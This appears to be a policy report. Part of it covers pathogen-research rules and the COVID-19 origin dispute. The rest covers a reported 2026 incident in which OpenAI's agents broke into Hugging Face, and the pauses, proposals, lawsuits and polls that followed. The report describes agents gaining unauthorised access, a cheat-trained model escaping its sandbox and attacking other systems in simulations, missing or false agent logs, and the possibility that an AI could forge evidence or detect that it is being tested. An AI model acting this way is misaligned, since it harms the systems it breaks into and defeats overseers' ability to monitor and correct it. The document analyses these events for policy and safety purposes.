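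The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they did so. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) had already presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic.

Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that other experts thought its vague wording could stop useful studies that were not very risky, and they have largely been right. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained that researchers had done some of these experiments safely for more than 40 years.

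The government released the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy itself, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, or recreating an extinct one. Federal money may not support research that has a substantial risk of producing any of them and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review less clear-cut projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

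The ban also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory, they could threaten every living thing, and in this case the US government acted before any disaster happened.

The policy does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new pathogens, unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. It also does not yet apply to privately funded experiments. It is less absolute than it sounds because officials are meant to weigh a project's possible medical benefits against the harm it could do. Lipsitch thinks it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" in practice, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

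The policy gave officials until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage allowed until January for the guidance. In mid-November Harvard Medical School still listed NIH's guidance as pending. By then, some suspended projects had been on hold for well over a year. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects stay paused until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

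| Measure | Main exemption | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' H5N1 pause, January 2012 | Tests on natural strains | Researchers lifted it in January 2013 |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | Tests on natural viruses | Case-by-case review replaced it in December 2017 |
| US policy, May 2024 | Work on countermeasures | Trump ordered its replacement the day before it took effect |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Privately funded research | Suspension lasts until the 2026 policy is working |
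| US policy, July 2026 | Privately funded and purely computational research | In force, but only partly set up by mid-November |

### Where the dispute over COVID-19's origin stands

US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and only the FBI has claimed even moderate confidence in its conclusion. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA favour a laboratory origin. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured an animal origin in a 2023 summary. The agencies were still divided in June 2026, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*.

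That month the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, released nearly 400 pages of documents. ODNI's announcement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, accuses Anthony Fauci, formerly the top US infectious disease official, of funding the work that caused the pandemic. *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* (DiResta, 2026) goes through the documents claim by claim and shows that they do not support this accusation. They confirm that US money reached coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which was already public knowledge, but identify no US-funded virus that became the pandemic virus.

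A May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus were present at the institute in 2019 (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). But the laboratory gave equal weight to a leak and a natural origin, because the conditions for an accident can exist without one happening.

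WHO's expert group reached no firm conclusion either. WHO (2025) announced that every hypothesis, including a laboratory leak, "must remain on the table". In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin, but that they need more data to be sure.

China has much of that data. According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, it has not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in the city's laboratories. Other governments have not shared their intelligence reports with WHO. Fauci told intelligence officials in 2021 that China's rapid clean-up of the market linked to early cases could have destroyed some evidence.

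The published evidence supports an animal origin better than a laboratory origin, partly because scientists can study the virus's genes and the pattern of early cases but not the Wuhan laboratories' records, which remain closed.

### Opposite lessons from the same pandemic

People who believe COVID-19 leaked from a lab usually want tighter limits on gain-of-function research, while those who believe it came from animals tend to see such limits as a distraction. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab" are far more dangerous than the research. Infectious disease experts cited in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warn that the 2026 restrictions could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

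Knowing how COVID-19 began would not by itself settle whether research that alters dangerous viruses is worth the risk. Laboratory accidents happen whether or not one caused COVID-19, and a natural origin would not prove that altering viruses helps to stop pandemics.

A ban on the riskiest experiments may be worthwhile even if they probably didn't cause COVID-19. For a rough calculation, suppose a ban costs $2 billion a year in lost knowledge, and another pandemic would cost $16 trillion, one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States. The ban is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a pandemic by more than 1 in 8,000 a year. If gain-of-function research had certainly caused one pandemic in the past 50 years, the risk would be about 1 in 50 a year, and a ban would be an easy choice. Even a 10% chance that it caused COVID-19 implies a risk of about 1 in 500 a year, sixteen times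 the threshold.

On these figures, people do not need to settle the dispute before they restrict the research. The case for a ban is weaker if the experiments also prevent pandemics, but this is hard to show because nobody can point to one they have prevented. The case is also weaker if the experiments move to countries with laxer rules, which is a serious problem for any country acting alone.

The dispute seems to have delayed restrictions and made them more partisan. The accidents of 2014 harmed nobody, but their causes were clear, and a funding pause followed in about three months. After COVID-19, which caused more than 20 million excess deaths, the government took over four years to publish a new review policy. Officials were busy with the pandemic for part of that time, but by 2021 laboratory safety had also become a partisan issue. The outright ban came from an administration that treats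 the leak as a fact. Because the ban is a condition on federal grants and not a law, a later president who disagrees could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped the 2024 policy.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments agreed more easily on measures that would be useful regardless of what had caused the pandemic. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. In the committee vote, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. The treaty calls for better laboratory safety but does not restrict gain-of-function research.

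Negotiators left the hardest question to an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half as a donation. Poorer countries want this promise to be firm because they fear they will supply the samples and then get the vaccines last. Countries with large drug industries worry about imposing too many obligations on their companies.

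The assembly asked for the annex by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. Even on that timetable, countries could not start signing until more than six years after the pandemic began. Governments agreed on the nuclear notification treaty only five months after Chernobyl, but that treaty, unlike this one, did not ask anyone to give up a fifth of a valuable product.

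### If the records of an AI attack were missing

An AI attack could lead to a similar dispute if records of it were missing or false, as some records of OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. After a more destructive attack, some people might conclude that an AI had tried to take over and call for limits on the most capable models. Others might blame human hackers or a software fault and argue that defenders needed more capable AI, and each side could demand proof that no longer existed.

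Investigators could put a preserved copy of the model in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it attacked. This would be a great advantage over those studying COVID-19, who cannot rerun the start of the pandemic. The developer would have to let outsiders run these tests, though, and the model might recognise that it was being tested. Victims, cloud companies and network operators would also have their own logs, so one organisation could not easily withhold all the evidence. Unlike a virus, however, an AI could forge evidence implicating someone else.

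The right response to an AI attack would also depend less on the cause than it does for COVID-19. If COVID-19 came from a wild animal, gain-of-function research had nothing to do with it. But even if human hackers had directed the AI attack, the model would still have been capable of carrying it out and its safeguards would have failed, so restricting the model would make sense whether it acted on its own or not.

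Restraint would be harder to enforce on AI companies than on virus researchers. The US government could pause most of the riskiest virus research by withholding grants, because it was paying for the work. AI companies have private money, so a government would probably need a law to stop them.

Governments could avoid some of the deadlock by deciding in advance what to do when records are missing. They could require developers to store logs where neither the AI nor the company's staff can alter them, and keep a suspect model out of use if its logs have unexplained gaps. China has faced few consequences for withholding evidence about COVID-19, but under such a rule an AI developer would lose revenue for every week it could not show what its model had done.

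## What companies and governments did after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and within weeks AI companies paused some of their own training. Congress had still passed no law in response by early December. After nuclear accidents, governments mostly decided how long to pause, and those pauses were far longer.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

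OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then decided job by job what else could restart. OpenAI says it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. Work on customer products continued.

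OpenAI announced the hold on 18 August and restarted the run ten days later. Its larger runs were for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not prevent the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. A company with a fixed amount of computing power for monitored work could do only about five sixths as much of it (1 ÷ 1.2), which is like losing two months of every year. The overhead varies a lot between jobs, however, and applies only to those that OpenAI monitors.

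OpenAI had two reasons to slow down: the break-in and evidence, announced on 7 August, that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a safety policy OpenAI first published in 2023 already required it to slow development in that case. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

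That fairly describes the limits on Astra but not the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. Its August account also lists the delayed training runs as part of its response.

### Anthropic's pause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. It still said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

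On 31 August, Anthropic revealed that it had in fact paused some training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for unreleased models. The company also suspended outside hacking tests of those models. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had stopped particular kinds of task, not the training of a whole model.

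Many of Anthropic's other changes came before July, so the break-in cannot have caused them. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Also in April, it began moving about 150 engineers to security and related work.

Anthropic also tested whether flawed training tasks could produce behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents. It trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's released models behaved much better. The result supports OpenAI's view that its training had encouraged the attack, and it gives companies a specific problem to fix during a pause, namely training tasks that allow cheating.

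Both companies chose for themselves when to pause and restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of rival AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow work on the most advanced AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

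The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, estimates from LinkedIn headcounts that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The break-in probably brought the letter more signatures and attention, but the letter does not mention it. The signatories said they worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast for humans to control. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that in June Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to pause. On the day the letter appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival companies for talking too much about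 doom.

In early September, the signatories of another letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), went further. They urged the leading companies to negotiate a framework for slowing down immediately, with outsiders checking that each company kept to it.

### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's limits

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September and that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors and because the break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars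 in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

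On 30 November 2026, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside audits, and the government could block dangerous training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of only 14 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

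In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that AI might be six generations of models away from a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days after each generation would delay that point by at most 84 days, while the proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because older models could keep helping with research during each wait.

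OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. This would suit the problem better than a fixed waiting period, since a company with poor safeguards would have to wait longer. But the companies would need a measure of ability they all trusted. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, which leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous.

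### Objections to letting the companies lead

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. He would rather make companies pay for the harm their products cause than make them seek approval first, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

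Critics of the AI companies share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that keep others from catching up.

The objection is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but it only weakly supports having no rules. Amodei's waiting period would fall mostly on Anthropic as long as it had the most capable models. Sacks's alternative would also have done little in July. A company expects to pay only for harm it causes that someone can trace to it, and the harm to Hugging Face was small compared with OpenAI's revenue. Payment also couldn't make up for a successful takeover.

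### Laws that did not require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The main triggers are deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in fell far below that threshold. The most relevant clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to pass a test had not raised the risk that much.

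New York's RAISE Act sets a similarly high threshold and was not due to take effect until January 2027. Even a report under the California law would have gone to officials, who may keep it confidential. The public learned what had happened because Hugging Face reported an attack and OpenAI then chose to admit responsibility.

These thresholds seriously limit what can be learned from failed attempts. The messages between agents in May and June were the best warning of the attack, but neither law would have covered them because they harmed nobody. A better rule would require developers to report whenever agents gain access they are not supposed to have, regardless of the damage. Developers might then file many trivial reports, but officials could sort through these far more easily than they could discover an unreported incident.

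### Lawsuits, an inquiry and a hearing

Courts and regulators responded by using laws not written for AI agents. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised computer access. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

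California filed its own lawsuit on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. None of these cases had produced a new binding standard by early December.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The chairman, Josh Hawley, asked why AI developers should not simply pay for whatever their systems break. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, replied that existing law might cover the break-in, but applying it would take a lot of confusing litigation. Criminal laws in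 particular often require proof of what a human intended. Ohm suggested strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, which means a company would pay even if nobody could prove it was careless.

### Competition with China

The senators disagreed about whether the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

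Gallego's point is reasonable but does not fully answer Ernst. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots with regulators, mainly to control what the chatbots tell people. A government could be strict about that and still want its companies to develop more capable models as fast as possible. None of the American companies' promises applied to Chinese developers, and as of December the two countries had not agreed to slow AI development.

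How much a slowdown would help China depends on how long it lasts. If American companies are six months ahead, a single 90-day wait would use up half their lead. Waiting 90 days after each of six models would delay them by 18 months, three times their lead. Even the 14-day wait would use up almost half of it over six models. These figures assume that Chinese companies keep working at full speed and learn nothing from American models, though they could study or copy them.

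Some people who want a much longer slowdown accept this reasoning and conclude that the United States has to negotiate. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if China refused a deal. If the lead is short, a brief pause to negotiate is also risky, because it uses up some of the time America would need if talks failed.

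### What binding rules changed

Before the break-in, the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models were already due to begin on 2 August 2026. Those rules require companies to report serious incidents, but it is unclear how far the rules cover a research model that a company never puts on sale.

New European rules on product liability were also due to start on 9 December. They treat software as a product and let people claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. But they protect only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used them to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.

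The strongest binding limits on American models also came before the break-in. In June the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models for several weeks to comply. Officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government could therefore stop a product quickly, but it was responding to the models' capabilities and had few published rules.

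The table separates the effects of the break-in from measures that were already under way.

| Measure | Under way before the break-in? | Role of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | No | Main cause |
| Limits on developing and releasing Astra | The policy dated from 2023 | Added stricter requirements |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | No | Led Anthropic to find incidents of its own |
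| Anthropic's security overhaul | Yes, since April | None at first |
| The employees' letter | Anthropic had called for a way to pause in June | Probably increased support |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | Amodei wanted mandatory testing in June | One of two stated reasons |
| Lawsuits and the Senate hearing | No | Main cause |
| US limits on advanced models | Yes | None |
| European liability rules | Yes | None |

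Amodei already supported mandatory testing before the break-in, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes, so it is hard to know how much the break-in changed. Even without it, faster AI progress might have led to much the same proposals a few months later.

### Whether this counts as restraint

Two companies racing to sell shares stopped some of their most valuable training, although no law required it and the known damage was small. This is the best evidence of unusual restraint. OpenAI also accepted a continuing cost for monitoring, which is more convincing than a promise. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no company could responsibly go on at full speed for much longer.

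The best evidence that competition won is that the companies never stopped selling their models. In the week OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run yet, and that OpenAI gave other AI models a significant role in supervising the training for the first time. OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor.

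Anthropic also skipped British government tests before releasing Mythos 5.1 that month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The US government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, so competition may not have been the reason.

The restraint was real, but it lasted only weeks and did not end the race. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 waited a year, but they had no product to sell. An AI company that waited that long could lose its customers to a rival. A more destructive incident would increase the pressure to stop, but companies would still have that reason to restart quickly unless their rivals also had to stop.

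## Public backlash and movements against AI

Voters could press governments to make AI companies pause for longer than the few weeks the companies chose themselves after the Hugging Face break-in. Most Americans already want AI to slow down, but few treat it as a priority when they vote. A disaster would probably do more to make them care about the issue than to change their opinion of it.

### What Americans wanted in late 2026

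In late September, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to a poll by the research centre AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

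Survey wording affects these figures a good deal. Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Even so, negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

People in many other countries are more hopeful. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries where many use AI daily tended to be more fearful (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found a similar divide, with more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. A backlash might therefore slow American and European companies while Asian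 ones carried on.

Americans mostly want AI made safer rather than banned. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

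Americans do not agree on who should be in charge of AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. A politician who took up the issue would have many potential supporters, but neither party has most voters' trust on it.

### Whether the break-in changed opinion

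The best comparison suggests that the break-in changed opinion very little. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September the figure was 53%. If each poll reached about 1,400 people, sampling error allows for anything from a fall of six points to a rise of two, so a large increase is unlikely.

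Americans were also worried about the pace of AI before July. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports 63% from a Pew Research Center poll, also taken before the break-in. AP-NORC's 64% in September falls between the two, so it shows no clear rise, though the pollsters may have worded the question differently.

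| View | Before the break-in | September 2026 | Same pollster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% | Yes |
| AI is developing too fast | 63% and 71% (2026) | 64% | No |
| Liberals worried that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% | Yes |
| Conservatives worried that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% | Yes |

The last two rows, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show a large change among liberals, but it could have happened at any time in three years. If the gap keeps growing, limits on AI could become a partisan cause, as laboratory safety did after COVID-19.

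Rutgers University may have the data for a sharper test. Its survey, described in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, ran from 5 July to 1 August, and OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in on 21 July. Researchers could compare answers from before and after that date, but they would need to check that the two groups were alike because the survey did not use a random sample.

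### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Warnings from people inside AI companies may have drawn more public attention than the break-in. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk.

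Several polls about AI catastrophe followed in quick succession. One found that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) links the result to warnings from industry figures. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in the same month, so these polls cannot show how much of the attention was due to Coxon.

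Warnings can also attract attention without changing people's minds. Quinnipiac conducted its September poll after these warnings and still found no increase on its question about harm in daily life. An insider's resignation can bring front-page coverage to a worry people already have, but it may not make many more people worried.

### Many worriers, few single-issue voters

Jain polled 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument between late May and early June (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that high.

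Most of the voters who put AI first must therefore have had other reasons, and jobs are an obvious one. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take over the motorway. About eight in ten adults in that poll wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, about as many as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

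Jain's poll predates the break-in and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date. If it is still roughly right, a disaster could raise it a great deal, because people who already believe the danger is real need only a reason to act.

### The votes against data centres

The strongest popular opposition to AI so far has targeted data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

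Earlier polls found similar reasons for opposition. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey around the same time found lower opposition, at 49%, with 30% neutral.

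Local campaigns against data centers may do little to control dangerous models. A town can refuse a building permit, but it has no say over how a company trains or tests its AI. The company can build elsewhere and run the same model there. It can also win over many opponents without making the model safer, by paying for its own power supply and using less water.

The industry is also spending heavily on politics. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those who put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support light regulation.

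On the other hand, the campaigns have taught thousands of people how to organise against AI companies and win. If enough towns refuse data centres, companies will have less computing power for new models. A disaster could give these campaigners a second, more frightening reason to oppose the same companies.

### PauseAI, StopAI and other groups

Groups that campaign specifically against dangerous AI were still small in early 2026. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt training of the most powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. Its volunteers lobby politicians and hold lawful protests. A London march that PauseAI helped to organise in February 2026 drew a few hundred people and was among the largest of its kind. By comparison, about 200,000 people rallied against nuclear power in New York six months after the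 Three Mile Island accident.

StopAI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AI that could match humans at most tasks. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. In September 2025 other activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Blockades attract attention but can reduce support for a movement. In experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people who read about disruptive or destructive protests supported the cause less.

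Petitions have attracted far more people than marches. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. Signing takes little effort, so the total is weak evidence of how many would march or change their vote.

A few people have turned to threats or violence. Wired reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a man previously associated with StopAI allegedly threatened its staff. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI condemned the attack. The same month, someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Neither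 attack injured anyone.

### Experiments on how people react to an AI accident

A survey experiment could estimate how an AI disaster would affect public opinion. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either a realistic report of an AI accident or a report of a similar accident without AI, then ask which laws they support. The difference between the two groups' answers would be the effect of blaming AI.

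*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments in which 10,800 people were shown different kinds of headlines about AI. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Although the study did not test reactions to an actual takeover attempt, it suggests that fear of one need not push aside other complaints about AI, so groups with these different concerns could work together.

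A less rigorous study used the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which participants recorded their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. The consultancy recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moving on to the break-in, and ending with future catastrophes. It says this order works with liberal and conservative men and women. But the study had no control group and measured only immediate reactions, so it cannot show whether the break-in would change anyone's vote.

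Even a good experiment would probably understate the effect of mass deaths, because reading a made-up report for two minutes is nothing like losing a relative or spending two weeks without electricity. The experiment would also miss what politicians and companies say after a real takeover attempt, which may matter as much as the attempt itself.

### What might follow mass deaths

A disaster can lead to lasting law if people can trace the deaths to a product and legislators already have a bill. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Congress had been arguing over a drug safety bill since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That requirement still stands. Plans for AI testing already exist, and most Americans support independent standards,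 so a clearly documented AI attack could also lead to lasting law.

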